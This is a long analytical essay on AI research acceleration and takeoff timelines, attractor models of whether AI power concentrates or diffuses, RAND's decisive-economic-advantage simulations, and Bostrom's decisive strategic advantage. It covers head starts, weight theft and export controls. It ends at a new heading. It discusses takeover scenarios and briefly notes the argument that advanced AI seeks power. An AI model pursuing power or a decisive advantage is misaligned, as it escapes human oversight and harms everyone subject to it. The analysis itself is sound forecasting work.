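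Cotra's estimate is most open to challenge on computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. The paper uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. For software progress to triple with no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to rise 7.4-fold. If both inputs rise together, each only has to triple.

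Tadepalli concludes that counting the extra chips "reduces the AI-attributed share of acceleration to <50%". As a rough check, when both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can spend far more on experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster. But the size of his correction depends on how many chips Anthropic added. If it added them because AI had made researchers more productive, AI also caused that part of the acceleration indirectly, though a loop running on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't include it.

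### How forecasters read the evidence

The AI Futures Project made the largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. They therefore thought it about as likely as not that the second milestone would follow the first within about a year.

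They reached the 2027 date by several methods.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on the speed of research | July or December 2027 |
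| Use a toy model by Davidson, assuming a software explosion happens | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed badly. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure doesn't fix whatever made that figure so unlikely in the model, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish what had gone wrong. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the runs that met this condition were accelerating less sharply than the others.

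Davidson separates two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how soon AI will take over AI research, and the other is whether progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He made a strong update towards an earlier takeover, since AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected and was improving faster too. To answer the second question he followed the loop around:

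- **From better AI to more research labour.** Labour seems to have grown a great deal while the index rose by only about two years' worth of progress, so he now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would cap the speed-up at several times the present pace.
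- **From more effort to better AI.** Some of the acceleration apparently came from AI progress getting easier, so he raised his estimate of this link a little.

Davidson says that doubting AI caused the acceleration doesn't fully answer the argument. If labour didn't rise much and other inputs didn't speed up either, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, which strengthens the last link. A sceptic would have to show that hiring or computing power for experiments grew unusually fast, as Tadepalli argues computing power did.

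In a version dated 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubled pace "rules out" the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. By 18 November he had softened this, writing only that it counted against the most extreme of them. The softer wording is better, because an acceleration at a company that was still adding chips can't show what would happen at one that had stopped.

Christiano's forecast changed too, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Christiano is the best-known defender of gradual progress, and his new forecast doesn't necessarily mean that he now expects a jump. In his 2021 example of smooth progress, the speed of research doubled in six months and then again in three.

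Mowshowitz thought much of the reaction came late, because AI companies had been describing faster progress for months. He still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

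In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam rejects the evidence behind the short forecasts and calls AI's real-world abilities "impressive but also dramatically inferior to those projected by influential AI forecasts". He compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. Extending METR's chart with scores from the capabilities index gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The central estimates from work inside OpenAI and Google are about 12 and 9 minutes, so the chart's figure is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

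If horizons double every 131 days, as METR's test results suggest, a 33-fold overestimate would delay the automation of research by only five doublings, or about 22 months. Slower growth would matter more, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. But four months is a short period, and his figures come from OpenAI and Google, whereas METR studied Anthropic. He considers whether Anthropic is far ahead, and calls it irresponsible for the company to withhold data that would help settle the question.

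### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining one

If AI doubled the pace of progress only once, a takeoff would last about half as long. If the acceleration feeds itself, each further step of progress will take less time than the one before. The two are hard to tell apart after a year. When a company adopts coding agents, its researchers speed up month after month as they learn to use them, which from outside looks like acceleration that feeds itself. The effect levels off once everyone has learned and people are spending most of their time on work the agents can't do.

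Total revenue growth can also accelerate when no company's growth rate has changed. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined rate rose towards Anthropic's, even if neither company was speeding up.

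Three hypothetical paths show how little one year of index scores can tell us about later progress. All three gain 29 points in the year from October 2025, compared with 15 at the old pace. On the first, a new method adds 14 points at once and progress then returns to the old pace. On the second, the pace doubles and stays there. On the third, each half-year's gain is 1.4 times the previous one.

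| Points gained since October 2025 | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump | 22 | 29 | 37 | 44 |
| Faster but steady pace | 15 | 29 | 44 | 58 |
| Accelerating pace | 12 | 29 | 53 | 86 |

The scores at six months differ, but a company releases only a few models in that time and each score is uncertain. METR's confidence interval alone is compatible with anything from about 22 to 42 points a year. Another six months would make the three paths much easier to tell apart, since they would add about 8, 15 and 24 points between October 2026 and April 2027. That comparison needs tests on which the best models don't already score close to the maximum. Such tests may be scarce, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research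 are becoming harder to measure.

Even a rising pace wouldn't prove that the loop could sustain itself without more chips. By the rough test that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Suppose that labour and experiments count equally, and that labour has risen tenfold, as Cotra says. Research effort has then risen about 3.2-fold (the square root of ten). If that happened evenly over the year's 29 points, and a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on Epoch AI's, each point added only about 4%. If it all came with the last ten points, each added about 12%, close to the threshold. The timing of the speed-up therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the next ten points add more than the last ten did.

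Controlled trials could measure this without relying on what staff believe about their own productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Both groups had AI, so the result shows only what the newer model added to the older one. It also covers a single task whose results are easy to check. Repeating the trial with each new model, on tasks that also require people to decide what is worth trying, would show whether each generation adds more than the last.

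Figures on staffing and on computing power for experiments would test Tadepalli's explanation directly. If progress slowed whenever Anthropic stopped adding chips, then the added chips caused much of the speed-up. Anthropic already has many of these records, and METR has seen some of them, including estimates of algorithmic progress that it could not publish.

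## What an attractor of AI development is and how one would be tested

Faster research doesn't by itself determine who will control the strongest AI. Some writers think the outcome depends little on anyone's plans, because AI development has an "attractor", a condition it tends towards from many starting points. In one version, that condition is concentrated control by one actor or a few. In another, it is diffuse competition among many. The term comes from mathematics, and most people who use it don't have enough evidence to support its literal meaning.

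### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state or set of states that a changing system approaches from a range of starting points. Those starting points make up its basin of attraction. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* compares such a basin to a drainage basin, where all surface water flows towards the lowest point.

Mathematicians don't agree on one definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, proposed two conditions. A starting point chosen at random must have some chance of leading to the attractor, and no smaller set may attract the same starting points. Milnor deliberately didn't require stability. One of his examples is a point on a circle that the system always approaches from the same side, so a tiny push past the point sends the system all the way round before it comes back. Most other definitions rule out such cases. Stability matters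 for AI because diffuse competition that ended at the first shock would hardly be where development settles. An attractor of AI development must therefore also be a state to which development returns after small disturbances.

A system can have several attractors. MathWorld's *Attractor* uses the word only for a set that can't be split into two attractors with separate basins. By that rule, the claim that AI will end up either concentrated or diffuse describes two attractors, and it predicts very little until someone specifies the boundary between their basins.

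An attractor claim covers what would happen from other starting points, which a trend doesn't. If the leading company's share of the world's AI chips rises from 20% to 30%, the cause may be a temporary shortage that hurts its rivals more. A forecast can also come true without an attractor, since one company may still lead in 2030 simply because its present lead is large. And however much people want AI to be widely shared, that doesn't make wide sharing stable. (Researchers also use "attractor" for the states into which a single model's conversations drift, which is a separate subject.)

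### Path dependence and lock-in

In *path dependence*, Puffert calls economic outcomes path-dependent when they depend on the path of earlier outcomes and not simply on current conditions. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes two forms. A process is outcome-dependent if the outcome in one period depends on earlier outcomes or on the period itself. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past.

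In early Stuart England, for example, men took turns in elected office. Past results affected who held a seat next, but in the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. Similarly, the lead in AI might pass between companies because of their histories, while the industry always settled at the same degree of concentration. Page's earlier draft, *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005), adds that history can affect which equilibrium is reached only if there is more than one.

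Page shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, though people often treat them as its cause. Returns are increasing when a choice becomes more rewarding as more people make it. Constraints can also produce path dependence, as when one company's purchase of scarce chips leaves fewer for everyone else. Evidence of economies of scale in AI therefore doesn't establish that an early lead determines the long-run outcome.

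Page uses "lock-in" to mean that one option becomes better than any other because enough people have already chosen it. Writers on AI usually use the term more broadly, for any state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse. In this broader sense, a dictatorship could be locked in even if almost everyone would be better off without it.

### A toy model

The following equation is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let s be the degree of concentration, from 0 for full diffusion to 1 for control by a single actor:

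rate of change of s = k × s × (1 − s) × (s − 0.6)

The constant k sets how fast s changes. When s is below 0.6, the last factor is negative and s falls, while above 0.6 s rises. Full diffusion and full concentration are therefore both attractors, and 0.6 is the tipping point between their basins. With k at 1 per year, three nearby starting points lead to very different results.

| Concentration at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
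|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A world that starts at 0.61 barely changes for five years, so an observer could easily mistake its slow movement away from a tipping point for a stable balance.

Doubling k halves the time development takes to reach an end state but doesn't change which one it reaches. So in this model, speed alone doesn't determine whether development ends up concentrated or diffuse. A faster takeoff would matter if it also moved the starting point or the tipping point, for instance by giving the first company a larger lead.

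Ecologists use similar models for lakes and grasslands. *Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner and colleagues, 2003) describes two ways to shift such a system: push its present state far enough, or change the conditions that govern how it behaves. If the system is pictured as a ball in a landscape of hollows, the first moves the ball and the second reshapes the ground. In the toy model, breaking up the leading company might cut s from 0.65 to 0.55, after which diffusion would continue unaided. A law that made it easier to change suppliers might instead raise the tipping point from 0.6 to 0.7, and a world at 0.65 would then drift towards diffusion without the leading company being broken up.

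The model can also produce lock-in. Suppose the cost of training rises so steeply that the tipping point falls below zero. Concentration is then the only attractor, and s climbs towards 1. If costs later fall and the tipping point returns to 0.6, s stays near 1 because it is well above the tipping point. This persistence of a state after the conditions that caused it have gone is called hysteresis.

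### RAND's model of lasting economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models in much more detail when a temporary lead in AI becomes self-reinforcing. The title refers to a condition in which feedback keeps widening a leader's advantage faster than imitation and investment can close it. It adapts Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination, but covers only economic strength.

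The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment (how widely each economy uses its AI) and hardware. Some versions add a gap in other capital. Once any initial head start has faded, the main equations are:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − a penalty if deployment outruns hardware

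change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity. Each λ is the rate at which a lead grows or shrinks on its own. With λx at −0.14, imitation would halve a technology lead in about five years. With a positive λx, the lead compounds, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other terms describe how one gap affects another. The leader learns to improve its AI by using it widely (β), better AI spreads faster through the economy (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). When hardware is scarce, the leader learns only from the deployment its hardware can support.

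These connections can sustain a lead even if imitation erodes every part of it. When hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative, the lead still grows if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, a different loop can sustain the lead. Income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. In the model, an intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance.

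Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months and inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the simulations, and the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years in about half. An online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the typical timing.

| | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
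| Runs that reached a hundredfold gap | 1,942 | 82 (80 through hardware, 2 through the flywheel) |
| Median time to reach it | About 10 years | About 14.5 years |
| Share avoided by strong "full-stack denial" | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Share avoided by strong "ecosystem containment" | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last two rows show what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. Full-stack denial means slowing the leader's research and restricting its hardware. Ecosystem containment means limiting how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

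The shares shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, would have an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The leader can dominate in the model without an explosion, but extreme dominance is then rare. In the diverging runs that stayed below a hundredfold gap, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

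The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess about leakage. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software. He assumed a fourfold speed-up, of which half would count towards the technology gap and only a quarter of that would stay with the leader:

0.5 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 per year ≈ 0.53

If rivals copied everything at once, the result would be zero, however fast the leader's research became. The figure also measures a steady difference in growth rates, whereas λx multiplies a growing gap, so once the leader's technology is more than about 2.7 times as good as its rivals', the equation gives it a bigger yearly gain than the calculation supports.

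### Two basins or two regimes

Sytsma describes two competitive regimes, one where leads fade and one where they compound. Working through an example shows that these are not two basins of attraction, although they look like them. In the example, hardware is plentiful, capital adjusts quickly, and λx and λz are both −0.2. Feedback is weak if β and ρ are both 0.1, and strong if they are both 0.3. The leader starts equally far ahead in technology and deployment.

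| | Leader's income relative to follower's at the start | After 10 years, weak feedback | After 10 years, strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Large lead | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 15 times |

Both leads shrink when feedback is weak and grow when it is strong. The size of the lead never changes the direction, so there is no tipping point like the 0.6 in the toy model. Feedback strength is a parameter, so convergence and divergence are two parameter regimes of the model. In the diverging regime, history can still affect which bloc dominates, but not whether one does.

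The equations change when deployment exceeds the available hardware, so a lead made up mostly of hardware could in principle behave differently from one made up mostly of technology. But doubling every gap at once would double all the later gaps, so the overall size of a lead still can't affect whether it grows or shrinks.

With two basins, a temporary push can have a lasting effect if it carries the system past the tipping point, but in a diverging regime it only delays the divergence. In the example with strong feedback, halving both gaps when the leader is 15 times as rich would leave the leader about four times as rich, but it would be 15 times as rich again after seven years. To prevent this, the follower has to permanently change the feedback or overtake the leader. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) similarly argue in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* that whether an ecosystem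 has alternative stable states radically changes the options for managing it.

Sytsma's simulated policies make lasting changes to the parameters. They fail against intelligence explosions partly because he gave them small effects. Even the strong version of full-stack denial lowers λx by only 0.06, when λx can be as high as 0.5. He also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Yet in the runs without an explosion, moving from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap raises the share of hundredfold gaps avoided from 30% to 93%. Acting late leaves less room before the gap reaches a hundredfold, but that would be true even without a point of no return.

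The online summary says that the dynamics have shifted "irreversibly" once a decisive economic advantage exists. The full report says explicitly that the outcome isn't permanent, which fits the equations better, since changing the parameters can reverse it. Sytsma acknowledges that the linear equations are an approximation. For example, if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some runaway leads would level off at a large but finite size. There would be two basins only if the feedback strengthened as the lead grew, so that only small leads faded.

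The model has only two blocs, so it also can't represent diffuse competition among many actors. Convergence in the model means parity between the two blocs, and each could still be controlled by a single government or company.

### Williams's claim that the order decides

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, argues that the order in which AGI and decentralised collective intelligence appear will settle the outcome irreversibly. Decentralised collective intelligence is a network whose many parts solve problems together without a central authority. Williams expects monopoly and a struggle for power if AGI comes first, and lasting cooperation if the network does. He therefore wants governments to delay AGI and speed up work on decentralised systems.

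The argument begins with the idea that a sufficiently advanced AI will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Williams adds that companies, armies and governments are likely to build AGI and keep it proprietary. Early designs then set the incentives for later ones, as early technical standards have often done. Unlike competition, cooperation needs support from the start, so a cooperative network that is built second may never get enough computing power to catch up.

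All this might make a transition difficult, but it doesn't establish two basins. Williams's most general equation says only that the state of intelligence changes at a rate that depends on the present state and on outside constraints. He asserts that the unknown function has tipping points but never specifies it. A second equation describes the share x of agents that cooperate:

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (payoff from cooperating − payoff from competing)

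If the payoffs are fixed, the strategy with the higher payoff wins from every mixed starting point, and the order of arrival makes no difference. There are two basins only if cooperation has the lower payoff when few cooperate and the higher payoff when many do. The toy model has this form, but its payoffs are made up to produce a tipping point at 0.6, and Williams gives no evidence about the real payoffs.

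His network equation supports the thesis even less. It sets the chance that a newcomer joins the AGI network equal to that network's share of existing connections. If AGI has 60 of 100 connections, the chance is 60%. When each newcomer adds one connection, the expected share stays at 60%, so nothing pushes it towards monopoly and there is no threshold. The equation is also an odd model for a theory about sequence. It describes a Pólya process, and Page points out that the future of such a process depends on how many times each outcome has occurred, not on the order.

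Williams relies on comparisons with physics to argue for irreversibility, including the Bose–Einstein condensate, a state that some gases enter when extremely cold. But a condensate disappears when it warms up. Elsewhere he says that leaving an attractor would take a large enough push from outside, which is a weaker and more plausible claim. He proposes testing the theory with simulations, historical cases and data on AI researchers and computing resources, but reports no results.

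The two outcomes also don't match concentration and diffusion. Several rival companies could each build AGI before any cooperative network existed. Williams would call this outcome AGI-first, but control would be diffuse unless one of the companies pulled ahead.

### Breakdown, control and a third attractor

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about threats to civilisation, applies the idea to technology in general. In two conversations published in August 2022, the first titled *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1*, he argues that technology is rapidly increasing people's power to create and to destroy. He sees two likely outcomes, which are chaotic breakdown and the authoritarian control that people build to prevent it.

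Benjamin Life's summary in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* adds that trying to escape either outcome leads towards the other. If anyone can use AI to build a weapon, a frightened public may accept total surveillance, but dismantling it for fear of tyranny brings back the original danger. The third attractor would be a society that spreads power and knowledge widely and grows stronger under stress.

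Taken literally, Schmachtenberger's claim means that societies in breakdown flee to control and societies under control flee back. Neither state would then be stable, and the attractor would be the cycle between them. He could avoid this problem by arguing that the flight begins earlier, in ordinary societies that fear one outcome and overshoot into the other. Breakdown and control could then both be stable, with present-day societies in an unstable position between them. But he would still have to explain why people can't escape either state.

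If the third attractor already exists, societies need only reach its basin; otherwise, they have to create the conditions that would make it stable. In the toy model, a stable balance at 0.5 could exist if there were tipping points at 0.2 and 0.8, so that s returned to the middle from anywhere between them. Institutions might create such a balance by checking the leader whenever it gets too strong and helping to contain dangerous actors whenever control gets too weak. Schmachtenberger's description gives reasons to want such a society, but no evidence that it would last.

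### What would count as evidence

Any test needs a measure of concentration chosen in advance. Candidates include the leading company's share of computing power, the number of developers within six months of the best model, and the number of actors who could refuse a government's or a rival's demands. Concentration can rise by one of these measures while it falls by another. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. That is evidence against a self-reinforcing lead in capability, at least at the time, but much weaker evidence about deployment or hardware, where the leaders could have kept or widened their advantage.

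The most informative evidence would be how leads of different sizes change.

| If AI development has | Small leads should | Large leads should | After a temporary push |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attractor, at diffusion | Shrink | Shrink | Development returns to diffusion |
| Two basins | Shrink | Grow | It changes course only if the push crosses the tipping point |
| A diverging regime like Sytsma's | Grow | Grow | The lead starts growing again |

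Researchers could look for this pattern after events that change a company's position for reasons unrelated to its earlier performance, such as a fire at a data centre, a leak of its model or a sudden export ban. If rivals quickly recovered from large setbacks, that would count against a concentrated attractor. If one company fell slightly behind and caught up, while another fell far behind and never did, that would suggest two basins. One such pair would be weak evidence, because the second company may have been worse run.

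Another test would be whether the effects of a policy or a shock last after it is reversed. Suppose a chip shortage drives small developers out of business and then ends. If they return once supplies reach the old level, the shortage caused the concentration and nothing locked it in. If they don't return, hysteresis becomes more plausible, though researchers would first have to rule out other lasting changes, such as higher training costs.

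Comparing many markets would help too, since some fields of AI have one dominant supplier and others have dozens. But two clusters of outcomes don't prove that there are two basins. The fields may differ in their costs or regulations, or some may still be moving towards the same outcome as the others. Even ecologists, who can disturb a pond or a laboratory culture and repeat the experiment, often find no alternative stable states. Schröder, Persson and De Roos reviewed such experiments and reported none in 38% of the systems tested.

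AI development as a whole happens only once, so nobody can restart it from a different point. A centralised AI industry that became decentralised and stayed that way without an outside push would still refute Williams's claim, provided he had said beforehand how much centralisation counts as irreversible. Confirming the claim is much harder, because an industry that stays concentrated for ten years could still be drifting slowly towards diffusion.

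## Whether a fast takeoff gives one actor a decisive lead

One actor could end up in control of AI, even if AI development has no pull towards concentration or diffusion, if it even once gained a lead large enough to stop everyone else from competing. Bostrom (2014) calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. The term applies whether or not the holder would use that advantage.

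Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff would produce such an advantage comes down to four premises:

- One project starts ahead of the others.
- Its lead grows as progress accelerates.
- The others can't copy its work or catch up in time.
- Its greater capability gives it power over them.

If a takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other began. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and none would get far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could have either outcome.

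### The head start

Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The country that came second was 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. He expects some gap to remain even if rivals can watch each other closely, because one team will have better people or find a better idea that the others may need months to adopt.

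The gap between the leading AI companies seems to have narrowed. *AI 2027* follows a single American company that stays ahead of its domestic rivals throughout. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Lifland says OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024, mostly because it had been the first to use much more computing power. Other companies then acquired large amounts too, and he now thinks a close race is more likely. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American leaders and dozens of strong Chinese developers.

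The Chinese developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two groups overlap. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the average lag for open models at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test these models.

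| Follower | Lag behind the frontier | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

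GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the leading American models. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so on its tests open-weight models were catching up. But Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did significantly worse than the newest leading models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

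The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmarks are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to public tests.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the lowest on record. This percentage gives little indication of how large the lead is in months. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. That was only about 5% of GPT-5.2's score of about 152, but it represented four months of progress.

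All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If a leader keeps its best model to itself for four months, a rival that appears to be four months behind is really eight months behind. Lifland expects a close race to shrink this hidden gap, presumably because a company that holds back a model for long risks losing customers to rivals.

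### How a lead grows

Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, some months later. The leader's advantage is then:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | 1 month behind | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
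| 3 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

A rival six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, and one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. Ord gives this wider gap as a reason self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the growing gap to that between two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

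Faster progress may already be widening capability gaps on a small scale. Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. A rival that followed the same path four months later would have gone from 5 points behind to nearly 10, while still being four months behind.

But the lead in time still matters, because the leader has each new ability to itself for only six months. If progress levels off, for instance because software approaches its physical limits, the rival catches up six months later unless the leader has used its 64-fold lead to stop it.

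Bostrom gives an example of a one-year takeoff. A project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, the two takeoffs overlap for half a year, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival's AI starts to drive most of its own improvement. A moderate takeoff can therefore produce a decisive lead if most of the acceleration comes at the end.

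It is much less clear how much of an advantage a factor of 64 would give the leader. If capability means effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year, a factor of 64 equals about 22 months of progress at that rate. The leader could run 64 times as many AI workers of the rival's quality, or somewhat fewer but better ones, but neither would make it 64 times as powerful.

How much the factor matters also depends on the leader's initial size. In a contribution to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. With a 64-fold gain, it would do $64 billion worth of work a year in a world economy of about $100 trillion. A country that already produced a tenth of the world's output would need a far smaller gain.

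### Copying and catching up

A rival could get a great deal of help from the leader, though the formula assumes it gets none. The most direct way is to steal the model's weights, the values that training sets, which fit into a file. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the weights too. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, argues that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories become much more secure.

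A successful theft of the leader's AI immediately removes the lead in software. Whether the thief then keeps up depends mainly on how many chips it has. A thief with as many chips as the leader could keep pace by putting the stolen AI to work on research, but one with far fewer would soon fall behind again and have to keep stealing. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading company's model in early 2027 and is still a few months behind later that year.

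Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, which researchers call distillation, but only if they can query it. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best models private, though it would give up the income from them. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how many agents might hold power after a takeoff, points out that renting out a secret AI may well be the most profitable way to use it. Rich competitors could then use the rented AI to build their own.

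Employees who change jobs take their old employer's methods with them. If AI does most of the research, fewer methods spread this way, because AIs don't change jobs and, as Bostrom says, competitors can't poach or bribe them. Faster progress also makes a former employee's knowledge go out of date sooner. If capability doubles every month, an engineer who left three months ago knows how to build a system with an eighth of the leader's current capability.

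Catching up is often easier than leading, since followers know which ideas worked. Bostrom compares the leader to a cyclist slowed by a headwind, who shelters the riders close behind but not those who drop too far back. Similarly, a follower may be unable to use discoveries that depend on systems it doesn't have.

Hardware is harder to copy than any of this, and governments can restrict it. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may lag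 by up to nine months, and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

These rules could lengthen America's lead over China without lengthening any American company's lead over the others. Government favour could lengthen one company's lead even without a fast takeoff. Lifland thinks that if officials used one company's AI for everything and did what its chief executive wanted, the company could probably crush its competitors even if their models were nearly as good.

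Rivals with plenty of chips and good spies are the most likely to catch up with the leader. Rivals are less likely to catch up if the leader keeps its best models private and lets AI do the research.

### From capability to power

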